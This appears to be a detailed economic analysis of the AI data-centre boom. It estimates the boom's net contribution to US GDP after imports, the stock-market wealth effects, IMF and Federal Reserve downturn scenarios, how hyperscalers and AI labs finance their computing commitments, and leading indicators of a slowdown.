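Statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP because the other components already include them. When a company buys a server assembled in Mexico, the full price counts as US investment. Subtracting the same price as an import cancels this out, so the purchase neither raises nor lowers US GDP.

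Suppose a company spends $100 on a data centre in Virginia: $70 on computers, $10 on communications equipment and $20 on construction. If American suppliers supplied everything, GDP would rise by $100. But Furman estimates that imports supply about 90% of the computers, 80% of the communications equipment and 10% of the construction.

| | Spending | Imports | Addition to US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
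| Computers | $70 | $63 | $7 |
| Communications equipment | $10 | $8 | $2 |
| Construction | $20 | $2 | $18 |
| Total | $100 | $73 | $27 |

Construction accounts for a fifth of spending on the AI build-out but two-thirds of what the build-out adds to GDP. Furman assumes that imports supply 75% of the build-out as a whole, and he thinks the true share could be higher.

The official figures may also be too low. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and keeps most of the price as profit, but factories in Asia make them. If the import figures include the full price of a chip, GDP leaves out Nvidia's profit unless statisticians record it elsewhere, such as under exports of services. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, warn that statisticians may not record all of it.

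Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. A company that spends $100 on data centres this year and $100 next year supports the same output in both years, so it adds nothing to growth in the second. Analysts on average forecast that the hyperscalers' capex will be $1.1–1.2tn in each year from 2027 to 2030. Even if the companies spend all of it, the build-out will add almost nothing to growth after 2027.

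### Why the estimates differ so much

The best-known high estimate is also Furman's. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his calculation that the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 without investment in information processing equipment and software. Those two categories accounted for 92% of growth. J.P. Morgan estimated that AI capital spending added 1.1 percentage points to growth, more than consumer spending did.

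Both figures overstate AI's contribution to growth because they include imported equipment. Furman's also covers all business software, much of which has nothing to do with AI. Growth was also weak, so any contribution looked like a large share of it. GDP shrank at a rate of 0.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and grew at 3.8% in the second, an average of 1.6%. J.P. Morgan's 1.1 points would be about 70% of that average, but only about a quarter of the 4.3% growth in the third quarter. Furman cautioned that without the AI boom, other sectors might have grown faster and made up about half of the difference.

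Carpinelli and her colleagues at the Bank of Italy subtracted technology imports from technology investment. This reduced the investment's contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to about 0.3. The contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They put the average at around 20% of growth, although their rounded quarterly figures work out to nearer 15%. Consumer spending contributed more in every quarter.

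Companies also bought computers and software before the AI boom, so some of this investment would have happened anyway. In *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute found that the kinds of investment most closely linked to AI added 0.76 percentage points to growth in the first half of 2025, compared with 0.4 points in an average year from 2007 to 2019. The difference is about 0.35 points, before subtracting any imports.

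Furman's November 2026 estimate adjusts for imports and earlier trends. Spending on data centres and their equipment was about 2.5% of US GDP, of which 1.3 percentage points were above the 2015 to 2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the build-out had raised GDP by a total of about 0.3% since mid-2024. That is worth about $100bn a year, or roughly two months of ordinary growth. The build-out had also lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points. Including the effect of the rise in AI companies' share prices doubles the effect on GDP to about 0.6%.

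| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman in 2025 | First half of 2025 | All information processing equipment and software, including imports | 92% of growth |
| J.P. Morgan | 2025 | AI capex, including imports | 1.1 points of growth |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Technology investment minus technology imports | 0.2–0.6 points, around 20% of growth |
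| Bivens | First half of 2025 | AI-related investment above its earlier average, including imports | 0.35 points of growth |
| Furman in 2026 | Mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2026 | AI investment above trend minus imports, after interest rates adjust | 0.3% of GDP in total |

Furman's later figure is the best guide to what the American economy would lose if building stopped, because it leaves out imports and ordinary technology spending. By this measure, the build-out also does little to create its own customers. Even including the stock market's effect, the build-out adds about $200bn a year to American output, less than half of the $474bn a year that Goldman says the companies need from their 2026 and 2027 capex alone.

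These estimates mostly measure the building of data centres rather than the services they sell. Household chatbot subscriptions count as consumption, while statisticians can count a lab's cost of renting computers to train a model as investment in research. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that technology industries, including their ordinary business, produced about 40% of US growth in the first half of 2025.

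They expect sales of AI services to add about as much to GDP each year as companies spend on new data centres, because a rack of Nvidia chips that costs $4.5m to install rents for $6.6–10.1m a year. Returns that high would settle the dispute about required revenue if they were typical, but the calculation uses advertised prices and assumes that customers rent the rack all year. Even Amazon puts the payback time at about three years. A business's spending on AI also need not raise GDP, as in the law firm example.

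### Share prices and household spending

People spend more when their shares rise in value, even if they don't sell any, which economists call the wealth effect. Bivens uses the standard estimate that each extra dollar of stock market wealth raises yearly spending by about two cents.

He considers what would happen if shares returned to a more normal price. American companies were trading at about 40 times their yearly earnings, close to the record set in 2000. A fall to 30 times earnings would cut share prices by a quarter, and American households, which own about $40tn of shares, would lose $10tn. If they cut their spending by two cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $200bn less, or about 0.65% of GDP when he wrote.

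Economists at the Banque de France estimate that Americans spend an extra 2.7 cents for each dollar their shares gain in value, according to Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), a post by the economist Menzie Chinn. They think rising share prices caused about half of the 2% growth in American consumption in 2025. Because consumption is about two-thirds of GDP, that would be about 0.7 percentage points of economic growth, more than AI capital spending contributed after subtracting imports.

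In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Mitra and Rapach (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, project substantial drops in consumption if the S&P 500 has a larger fall of 25%, 35% or 50%. The table applies Bivens's $40tn and the two estimates of the wealth effect to the same falls, using US GDP of $32.6tn.

| Fall in share prices | Wealth lost | Cut in yearly spending | Share of US GDP |
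|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $10tn | $200–270bn | 0.6–0.8% |
| 35% | $14tn | $280–380bn | 0.9–1.2% |
| 50% | $20tn | $400–540bn | 1.2–1.7% |

A 50% fall in share prices would be about as large as the one between 2000 and 2002. But the fall could take more than a year, which would spread out the loss. Bivens also points out in his slides, *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, that AI-related companies account for only 50–60% of the rise in share prices since 2022. If other shares held their value, households would lose less.

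Furman's estimate of the stock market's contribution, about 0.3% of GDP, is much lower than these figures because it includes only gains on AI shares. Furman also assumes that the Federal Reserve raises interest rates in response to the extra spending, which discourages home buying and business investment. The Economic Policy Institute does not account for this response when it says, in *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, that capex and the wealth effect together add more than a percentage point to growth.

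The difference matters for predicting a downturn. Bivens thinks a sudden end to both effects could come close to causing a recession. Furman estimates that it would not, because interest rates would fall and support other spending.

### When the forecast already contains the boom

Forecasts of economic growth already include the AI boom. In October 2026 the IMF raised its forecast for world growth in 2026 from 3.0% to 3.1%. Lawder (2026) reports in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* that strong AI investment was offsetting the damage from the war in the Middle East and high energy prices.

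This makes it easy to argue in a circle. Suppose an investor says that AI will pay for itself because 3% annual growth will give customers the money to buy it. Part of that growth comes from building data centres, which companies are doing because they expect customers to pay. A growth forecast that assumes the boom will continue is therefore not independent evidence that the investment will be profitable.

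A forecaster can avoid the problem by taking the boom out of the forecast. Furman's method has four steps:

1. Add up spending on data centres and the equipment in them, which comes to about 2.5% of US GDP.
2. Subtract what companies would have spent without the boom. Extending the trend of 2015 to 2022 leaves 1.3% of GDP.
3. Subtract the three-quarters that comes from abroad, which leaves about 0.3%.
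4. Work out how interest rates, jobs and other spending would change without it.

The last step needs a model of the whole economy. Furman uses FRB/US, a set of 284 equations that the Federal Reserve has used for forecasting since 1996. In *What If?*, he first adjusts the equations until the model reproduces what happened, quarter by quarter. Then he changes only AI spending and solves the model again. The gap between the two results is the estimated contribution of AI spending.

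In the same model, an end to the boom, in which building returns to its old trend and AI companies lose their share price gains, lowers US growth by about half a percentage point in 2027 and a quarter of a point in 2028. The IMF expects the American economy to grow by 2.3% in 2027, so without the boom it would grow by about 1.8%. The true figure might be slightly higher, because the IMF already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate.

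The consistency test would change little if the boom ended. The test used a $5.5tn rise in US GDP between 2026 and 2030. If the end of the boom left 2030 GDP 0.6% lower, the rise would be about $5.3tn. Revenue of $2.4–3.0tn would then equal 45–57% of the rise, instead of 43–54%.

This circularity is a bigger problem for forecasts that also assume AI will raise productivity. In the substantial scenario from Korinek and colleagues, AI adds 8.3% to US GDP by 2030, or about $3.2tn. Anyone who uses that scenario to show that customers can afford AI has already assumed that AI works very well and that most firms have found uses for it.

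Furman's method depends on what other companies would have done without the boom. Private investment outside data centres and their equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1% in 2026. Construction of factories, offices and other business buildings, excluding data centres and power, fell by 13% in a year. If AI projects caused the fall by pushing up interest rates and building costs, other construction would recover when those projects stopped. Bivens blames similar weakness in 2025 on tariffs and uncertainty about government policy. If those are the causes, the end of the boom would not bring a recovery.

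Furman also warns that the model tends to show small effects. Its equations rely heavily on evidence from calm periods and it represents the financial system poorly, so it is a better guide to a gradual slowdown than to a panic.

### Official scenarios for an AI downturn

*Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, judged the risks to the economy and the financial system to be moderate. It added that the boom could last only if AI companies met investors' high expectations for their earnings. Spending plans have grown since then, and the IMF's scenarios have become more severe.

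| Source | What goes wrong | Effect | Main channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | AI shares fall moderately and borrowing becomes harder | World growth 0.4 points lower | Share prices and credit |
| IMF, October 2026 | AI or its profits disappoint and investors lose confidence | World growth up to 1.3 points lower in 2028 | US investment, Asian exports, share prices and the dollar |
| Furman, using the Federal Reserve's model | Building returns to trend and AI share gains disappear | US growth 0.5 points lower in 2027 and 0.25 points lower in 2028 | Share prices and US investment |

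The IMF described the milder scenario again in January 2026, in *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom*. The severe scenario comes from the IMF's autumn forecasts, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report. The IMF says the severe scenario is not a forecast and does not assign it a probability.

In another IMF scenario, AI succeeds but chipmakers and other suppliers cannot keep up. Inflation and interest rates rise, and growth slows for a while before the productivity gains arrive. In a third, optimistic scenario, growth is strong and inflation is low.

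Share prices could fall even if AI raises productivity. In April 2026 the IMF warned that strong competition might reduce the profits investors expect from AI. Companies would then invest less and markets could fall sharply, although customers would still get the productivity gains.

The IMF's global loss is larger than Furman's loss for the United States partly because the IMF assumes a loss of confidence, which his simulation leaves out. Imports also shift much of the damage to other countries. In the Virginia example, $73 of every $100 supports output abroad, and that output would be lost if the project stopped. In September 2026, South Korea's exports were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were a fifth higher. Kurtenbach reports that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, so exporters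 would have few other buyers.

Private forecasters broadly agree that a retreat from AI investment would slow American growth without causing a recession. Capital Economics, a research firm, expects this because data centre projects take a long time to finish and technology companies have hired few people, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). The forecast depends on demand for AI services staying firm. The firm thinks Taiwan and South Korea would suffer more than the United States. UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from economists at the University of Hawaii.

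Chinn considers a smaller shock, a permanent $3tn loss in share values. If people spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar lost, spending would fall by about $81bn, or 0.25% of GDP. He expects the economy to keep growing in that case, but adds that a disorderly fall in markets would make people more uncertain, which would reduce spending further.

### Comparison with the telecoms bust

The fall in American technology investment in 2001 was worth about 0.7–0.8% of GDP, and the economy had only a mild recession that year.

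The AI build-out would have to shrink by about 30% to produce a fall of the same size. Since most of the equipment comes from abroad, American GDP would directly lose only about 0.2%. The loss would be larger if the boom continues. Van Nieuwerburgh's September forecast, summarised in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*, puts the build-out at an average of 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. Furman estimates that if spending keeps rising by half a percent of GDP each year, the build-out alone will support about 0.7% of GDP by the end of 2028, more than twice as much as now.

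A fall in share prices is a greater danger to the economy than it was in 2001. The IMF calculates that the American stock market was worth 132% of yearly output in 2001 and 226% in January 2026. The same percentage fall would now destroy about 1.7 times as much wealth relative to the size of the economy.

The Federal Reserve softened the 2001 recession by cutting its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% within the year. It could cut rates again, but Furman notes that inflation is already above the Fed's target. If energy prices kept inflation high, the Fed might have to cut rates more slowly.

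Bivens points out that the losses of 2001 did not spread through the banks, because investors had funded most of the failed companies by buying shares. When Pets.com closed, for example, the losses fell mainly on its shareholders. He found little sign of dangerous borrowing in the national figures for 2025, but the hyperscalers have borrowed much more since then. In October 2026 the IMF warned that rising debt could itself set off a fall in AI shares (Landymore, 2026, *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy*).

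## Whether funding can last until the revenue arrives

AI companies pay for data centres years before they collect the revenue from them, and the chips wear out in the meantime. Even a successful investment therefore needs money from other sources at first.

Suppose a company spends $100bn on AI equipment in its first year, $200bn in its second and $300bn in every later year. Each $100bn brings in $30bn a year after running costs. The income starts the year after the purchase and lasts five years, which gives a return of about 15% a year.

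| Year | Spending, $bn | Income, $bn | Outside money needed so far, $bn | Same, if customers start paying a year late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| 3 | 300 | 90 | 480 | 570 |
| 4 | 300 | 180 | 600 | 780 |
| 5 | 300 | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| 6 | 300 | 360 | 570 | 930 |

Every purchase is profitable, but the company still needs $630bn from lenders and shareholders before its income overtakes its spending in the sixth year. If customers start paying a year late, the chips earn money for only four years. The company then needs $930bn before interest, and its return falls to about 5%. After two years, total funding in the two cases differs by only $30bn, so lenders would struggle to tell which case they were funding.

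### The size of the build-out

In the paper he presented at a Brookings Institution conference in September 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts of data centres in the United States by 2032. At $41bn per gigawatt, they would cost about $7.5tn. Companies would also start paying for another 118 gigawatts that open after 2032. Total spending from 2025 to 2032 would be $10.3tn, or about 3.6% of GDP a year. The table compares that share with the averages for earlier American booms in Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft.

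| Boom | Years | Average investment, share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI, forecast | 2025–2032 | 3.6% |

The AI figure is a forecast based largely on announced projects, some of which developers may never build. His total has changed twice since March, when it was $8.2tn. But the comparison with railways does not depend on the forecast, because data centre spending was already about 2.5% of GDP in 2026 by Furman's measure.

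### What the companies can pay for themselves

Fitzgerald calculates that the yearly free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $151bn to $62bn in one quarter. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) gives figures for each company. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row. Meta's was −$2.1bn in the third quarter, on capex of $34.9bn, so its operations brought in about $33bn. Amazon's was −$42.4bn over twelve months, compared with +$14.8bn a year earlier. Only Microsoft had much left over, at $18.6bn for the quarter, partly because it could not add capacity as fast as it had planned.

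PIMCO estimated that capex would take about 94% of the five largest cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, up from 40% in 2023. It assumed capex of $690bn in 2026 and $870bn in 2027, which implies operating cash flow of about $735bn and $925bn. The companies' latest capex guidance for 2026 is $800–820bn, and analysts' average forecast for 2027 is at least $1.1tn. If the cash flow figures are right, capex will exceed operating cash flow by $65–85bn in 2026 and by at least about $175bn in 2027, before any dividends.

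If operating cash flow stays at the 2026 level, the shortfall in 2027 will be about $365bn. Part of the forecast growth in cash flow comes from AI, so the companies would need twice as much outside money after their AI sales had disappointed lenders.

The same five companies have had no trouble raising money so far. They borrowed $326bn in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence figures that Global Rift quotes. That is far more than the estimated shortfall, so some of it must have gone to other things, such as dividends or cash reserves.

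Companies can also sell shares. Meta has created a new class of shares that it can sell without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). By late October it was selling $35bn of stock as part of a $60bn plan, according to *Hyperscalers Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). Meta still had more than $82bn in cash and securities.

Marcuard Family Office's *AI as a macro force* cites an estimate by the investment firm Apollo that about half of all bonds issued by financially strong companies in 2026, up to May, were related to AI. Many bond funds limit how much they hold in one industry, so AI companies may have to offer higher interest to keep selling bonds at this pace.

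Hyperscalers have less freedom to cut spending than the shortfall alone suggests. At the end of September, for example, Alphabet had $924bn of future purchase commitments, more than four times its 2026 capex. It had a further $152bn of other obligations, including leases that had not yet started.

### Who bears the losses

Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the hyperscalers' computing needs will take $2.9tn of investment from 2025 to 2028, with outside investors supplying more than half. The main funding arrangements differ in who owns the data centre and who loses money if nobody needs it.

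| Arrangement | How it works | Who loses if demand disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| Cash or ordinary bonds | The technology company owns the data centre and owes any debt | Its shareholders, and its lenders if the whole company fails |
| Lease | A developer owns the building and the technology company rents it | The tenant until the lease ends, then the developer and its lenders |
| Joint venture | The technology company and an investment fund own the site together | Both owners in proportion to their shares, then the lenders |
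| Special-purpose vehicle | A separate company exists only to own the asset and owe the debt | Its owners, then its lenders, who have no claim on the technology company without a guarantee |
| Private credit | An investment fund lends money directly, usually holding the loan until the borrower repays | The fund's investors, such as pension funds |

A single project can combine several of these. Meta's Hyperion data centre will have about two gigawatts of capacity and cost around $30bn. That is $15bn per gigawatt, which probably covers the buildings and power but not most of the chips. Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5bn. Their joint venture, Beignet, then borrowed $27bn through special-purpose vehicles in October 2025. Debt therefore pays for about 90% of the project, compared with 25% of the assets on Meta's own balance sheet.

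Meta will rent the whole site from 2029 under five leases of four years each. It can leave when any lease ends. The owners would then sell the site, and Meta would have to pay the difference if the price fell below a guaranteed minimum. Because of this guarantee, the credit rating company Standard & Poor's rated the debt only one notch below Meta's own.

Beignet pays interest of 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. The difference adds up to more than $5bn over the life of the debt, and Meta pays it through higher rent. In return, neither the future rent nor the guarantee appears as debt in Meta's accounts. Moody's found that hyperscalers had about $970bn of lease commitments, of which $660bn did not appear on their balance sheets.

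Most of the risk in Hyperion therefore stays with Meta, although its reported debt does not show it. A developer whose tenant gives no guarantee is in a weaker position, because the tenant can move its work to its own data centres when the lease ends, and the developer still has to repay its loans.

Investors have begun to fund chips in the same way. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were reportedly arranging about $36bn of debt for a vehicle that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that holders of the lowest layer of debt, $4.5bn, would normally lose money first, and that the chip company Broadcom would support the value of the layers above. Investors have long funded aircraft with leases like these, but an aircraft keeps its value much longer than a chip.

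Few labs could borrow this much on their own, because OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating. They mostly rent computing capacity from hyperscalers, whose good ratings reassure the lenders. If a lab stopped paying, the hyperscaler would still owe its own rent and interest.

### What the labs have promised to pay

Anthropic's prospectus for its November 2026 share offering has the most detailed account of a lab's spending commitments. As of November, Anthropic had agreed to spend $900.9bn, nearly all of it on computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7bn is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6bn before the end of 2030. Most of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

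Anthropic could avoid only part of this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8bn, about a quarter of the total at the time, came with conditions or rights to end the contract. The terms vary a good deal between suppliers, as Sean (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*:

- **Google** is due at least $121.3bn by July 2033 and **Amazon** at least $110.0bn by April 2036. If Anthropic uses less computing than it promised, it has to pay the difference.
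- **Microsoft** is due at least $44.9bn by June 2033. Anthropic can cancel only if Microsoft breaks the contract, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.
- **SpaceX** agreed in May 2026 to rent Anthropic computers for $1.25bn a month until May 2029. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to a passage from SpaceX's filing that Willison (2026) quotes.

The minimum payments to the three clouds total $276bn, about 15% of their combined backlog, and make that part much firmer than an ordinary customer's contract.

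Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). At the end of June it had about $10.8bn of contracted sales still to deliver, 15% of what it owes suppliers over the following year. So far, though, existing customers have increased their spending, which by September was about nine times what it had been a year earlier.

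Committing to too little computing in advance is also expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6bn in the second quarter to $17.0bn in the third, but its operating profit of $974m became a loss of $567m. Anthropic attributes this mainly to $5.0bn of computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and to a $2.0bn non-cash charge for matching staff donations. Amodei has said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay for its computing if demand falls short.

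According to its prospectus, Anthropic owes about $381bn for computing between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or $117bn a year. Computing cost 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. To keep that ratio, Anthropic would need revenue to average about $200bn a year over the period, three times its third-quarter revenue scaled up to a full year. Sales would have to grow by about 50% a year until 2029. That is plausible, since sales grew twelvefold in the year to September 2026, but it leaves little room for a slowdown like the one in cloud computing in 2022 and 2023.

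Anthropic could get through a bad year or two. It had $131.9bn of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share offering raised another $81.3bn. Together, these would cover three years of supplier payments at next year's rate.

Some of its other funding is less dependable. Broadcom has agreed to lend up to $42bn towards the cost of renting chips, at 9% interest that Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic borrowed it all at once and paid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65bn. Google can make $30bn of its funding depend on revenue targets, so that money could be unavailable when Anthropic most needs it.

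The figures for OpenAI are less reliable because they come from press reports and analysts' estimates. Global Rift reports that Altman has signed infrastructure commitments of roughly $1.4tn over eight years, an average of $175bn a year. OpenAI does not expect a profit until 2029 or 2030, when it would need revenue of nearly $200bn a year. The average annual commitment would take almost 90% of that revenue, so OpenAI will probably have to delay or cancel some commitments, or raise much more money. HSBC analysts estimate the gap between OpenAI's plans and its secured funding at about $207bn.

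### How interest rates affect the calculation

When interest rates rise, lenders and shareholders want a higher return from AI projects. The table shows the annual revenue needed, before running costs, to repay $1tn of assets if the cost of capital rises from 10% to 12%.

| $1tn of assets | Cost of capital 10% | Cost of capital 12% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment that lasts five years | $264bn | $277bn | 5% |
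| The same equipment, with no revenue in the first year | $347bn | $369bn | 6% |
| Buildings that last 20 years | $117bn | $134bn | 14% |

The two-point rise in rates adds about $14bn a year for equipment, or $27bn if running costs take half of revenue. Going a year without customers adds $83bn, six times the $14bn. Higher rates matter more for buildings, whose owners wait longer to recover their money, but most of the spending goes on equipment. A moderate rise in rates would therefore not make AI investment unprofitable by itself.

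The AI boom could cause part of the rise. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the boom raises the interest rate on safe assets by about half a percentage point and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares by about three points. If the cost of capital for AI equipment rose by the full 3.5 points, from 10% to 13.5%, the required revenue would be about $288bn a year for each $1tn, 9% more than before.

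Interest rates may also stay high because of inflation. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, argues that firms adopting AI may see their costs rise before their productivity does, because they first have to reorganise work and prepare their data. In that case the Federal Reserve would have less reason to cut rates while AI companies were borrowing most.

High interest rates also weaken industries that are expected to buy AI services. An IMF article (March 2026) describes a two-speed American economy in which AI-intensive industries are growing quickly while construction, manufacturing and other industries sensitive to interest rates fall behind.

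In a recession the central bank would normally cut its rate, but nervous lenders often charge risky borrowers more at the same time. Microsoft would probably borrow cheaply, while a new company that owned one half-built data centre might not be able to borrow at all.

### How dangerous the borrowing is

In January 2026, the BIS judged the risks to be moderate for several reasons. *Financing the AI boom* found that AI-related investment in the United States had risen by about 1% of GDP, similar to the rise during the shale oil boom of the 2010s and half the rise in technology investment during the dot-com boom. Private credit funds had lent more than $200bn to AI-related companies, but those loans made up only about 5% of the average fund's lending. The large technology companies had started with much less debt than other firms.

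The BIS bulletin found that private credit funds charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points above the standard market rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charged other borrowers. Lenders therefore treated AI companies as about as risky as other borrowers, while share prices implied exceptionally high profits. The bulletin concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were expecting too much. It also found that economic growth slowed by more than a percentage point on average after earlier investment booms ended.

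Events have since weakened the reassuring part of that judgement. The bulletin cited forecasts that yearly data centre spending in the United States would rise by $100–225bn over five years. The five hyperscalers' capex, which is global and includes some spending on things other than data centres, is rising by more than $400bn in 2026 alone. Their borrowing has tripled. The BIS estimated that private credit to AI companies might reach $300–600bn by 2030, while Morgan Stanley expects private credit to supply about $800bn for data centres by 2028. The funds' average exposure may still be small, but that is the reason for reassurance most worth checking again.

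Bivens considers the financing of AI investment less fragile than that of the housing bubble. The hyperscalers' older businesses still produce hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and the companies could repay most of their debts even if AI earned very little.

Shareholders may lose patience before lenders do. Meta's results for the third quarter of 2026 beat forecasts, but its shares fell 7% the next day, after the company raised the lower end of its spending plans and gave no figure for 2027. Phillips takes this as a sign that investors are growing wary and points out that the boom needs them to keep supplying money. Gibson (2026), in *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence*, reports that GlobalData, a research firm, also thinks the borrowing is testing investors' confidence.

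Less than a month later, Anthropic held the largest share offering in history. The shares closed their first day about 17% above the offer price, valuing the company at roughly $1.76tn. Investors are apparently still willing to wait for a company whose sales are growing very quickly, but are less patient with one that spends heavily and has little separate AI revenue.

Van Nieuwerburgh expects many individual investments to fail but does not think AI is a mistake. He told Columbia Business School that in large build-outs "we get overexcited and accrue too much debt". In his March draft he called it premature to conclude that AI infrastructure threatened the whole financial system. But he found that shares in data centre owners, which used to be relatively steady, now move up and down about as much as the stock market. Investors who bought them for safety would probably lose money when other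 investors did.

Global Rift places the test in 2027 and 2028, when depreciation will coincide with loan renewals and computing contracts coming due. The private loans in the BIS's data suggest a slightly later date. They last 4.7 years on average, so many loans made in 2025 will need renewing around 2030, when chips bought in 2025 will be about five years old.

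## Signs that would reveal a slowdown

For the first few years, a company's funding looks much the same whether customers will pay on time or late, so lenders and investors have to look elsewhere for warnings. A leading indicator is a figure that changes before the thing it helps to predict. A useful leading indicator of a fall in AI capex moves well before companies cut spending, is published often, and rarely moves when no cut follows.

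Few figures give a warning that is both early and reliable. Share prices change every trading day, but the economist Paul Samuelson pointed out in 1966 that they had signalled recessions that never came. GDP figures give fewer false alarms, but they come out about a month after the quarter ends, when companies have already cut spending.

A slowdown would probably appear first in the figures that reflect the earliest decisions. Investors revise their view of future profits daily. Customers' decisions about how much computing to rent affect its price within days or weeks. Longer contracts, company budgets and chip deliveries follow, and data centres appear in the statistics last.

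Soto, Thieu and Allen, who work at the Federal Reserve Board, collected public figures for tracking the build-out in their July 2026 note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They concluded that AI was still in a building phase, with only limited effects on jobs. The table below adds credit, share prices and backlog, which their list leaves out.

| Indicator | What it measures and who publishes it | Latest reading | Sign of trouble | How it can mislead |
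|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Investors' view of future profits; stock exchanges, daily | Nasdaq nearly 12% below its record on 5 November 2026; another 2.4% fall on 4 December | AI shares fall by 20% while other shares hold up | Politics and interest rates move shares too |
| Credit spreads | Extra interest that companies pay; index providers, daily | High 70s of basis points for strong companies in late November | Spreads for AI borrowers rise by half while others stay level | Averages hide weak borrowers |
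| Chip rental prices | Cost of using an AI chip for an hour; price trackers, daily or weekly | $9.52 for Nvidia's B200 and $10.85 for its B300 in late November | Prices of the newest chips fall by 25% in three months | Better chips make older ones cheaper |
| Memory prices | Export prices of memory chips; Bank of Korea, monthly | Rising in mid-2026 | Three monthly falls while chip output is also falling | New factories lower prices too |
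| Business adoption | Share of firms using AI; US Census Bureau, every two weeks | About 18% at the end of 2025 | No growth for three months | Light users count as much as heavy ones |
| AI labs' revenue | Sales to end customers; press reports, and company filings each quarter | OpenAI's run rate about $50bn at the end of November | Growth below 10% a quarter across the labs | One lab can lose customers to another |
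| Backlog | Contracted cloud sales; company filings, quarterly | Up about 7% from June to September 2026 | The total falls | A few labs account for much of it |
| Capex guidance | Companies' spending plans; results announcements, quarterly | About $800–820bn for 2026 | Two companies cut their plans by 15% or more | Power shortages and permit delays |
| Chip sales | Deliveries to data centres; chipmakers, quarterly, and South Korean customs, monthly | South Korean exports up more than 80% in the year to September 2026 | Two quarterly falls in a row | Hyperscalers may switch to their own chips |
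| Measured investment | Construction and computers; Census Bureau, monthly, and Bureau of Economic Analysis, quarterly | About 2.5% of US GDP in 2026 | Two quarterly falls in a row | Includes ordinary office computers |

The thresholds are rough judgements that nobody can test properly, because there has been only one AI build-out. The threshold for the labs is 10% because the industry's revenue must grow at least 50% a year, or a little over 10% a quarter, to reach the level in Williams's comparison.

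### Share prices and credit

Since 2020 the Nasdaq Composite, an index of mainly technology shares, has fallen by more than 20% three times: in early 2020, in 2022, and between December 2024 and April 2025. Hyperscalers' capex fell only after the 2022 drop, by just 3% on Vanguard's figures. A large fall in share prices is therefore poor evidence by itself that hyperscalers will cut capex.

A credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays compared with the US government, quoted in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, put the average for financially strong companies in the high 70s of basis points at the end of November. With the government paying about 5% on ten-year debt, such a company would pay about 5.8%. Brill manages bonds at Invesco, which may own some of this debt.

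That average covers many companies that have nothing to do with AI. A better measure of demand for AI debt is the extra interest a company offers on a new bond, compared with its existing bonds. 赵 gives Goldman's estimate that AI companies paid about 18 basis points extra in early November, while other companies paid less than 7. AI companies had paid about 8 on average since the start of 2025. On a $25bn bond, 18 basis points cost $45m a year, which is a small sum for Amazon, but the jump suggests that investors needed a higher return to buy AI debt.

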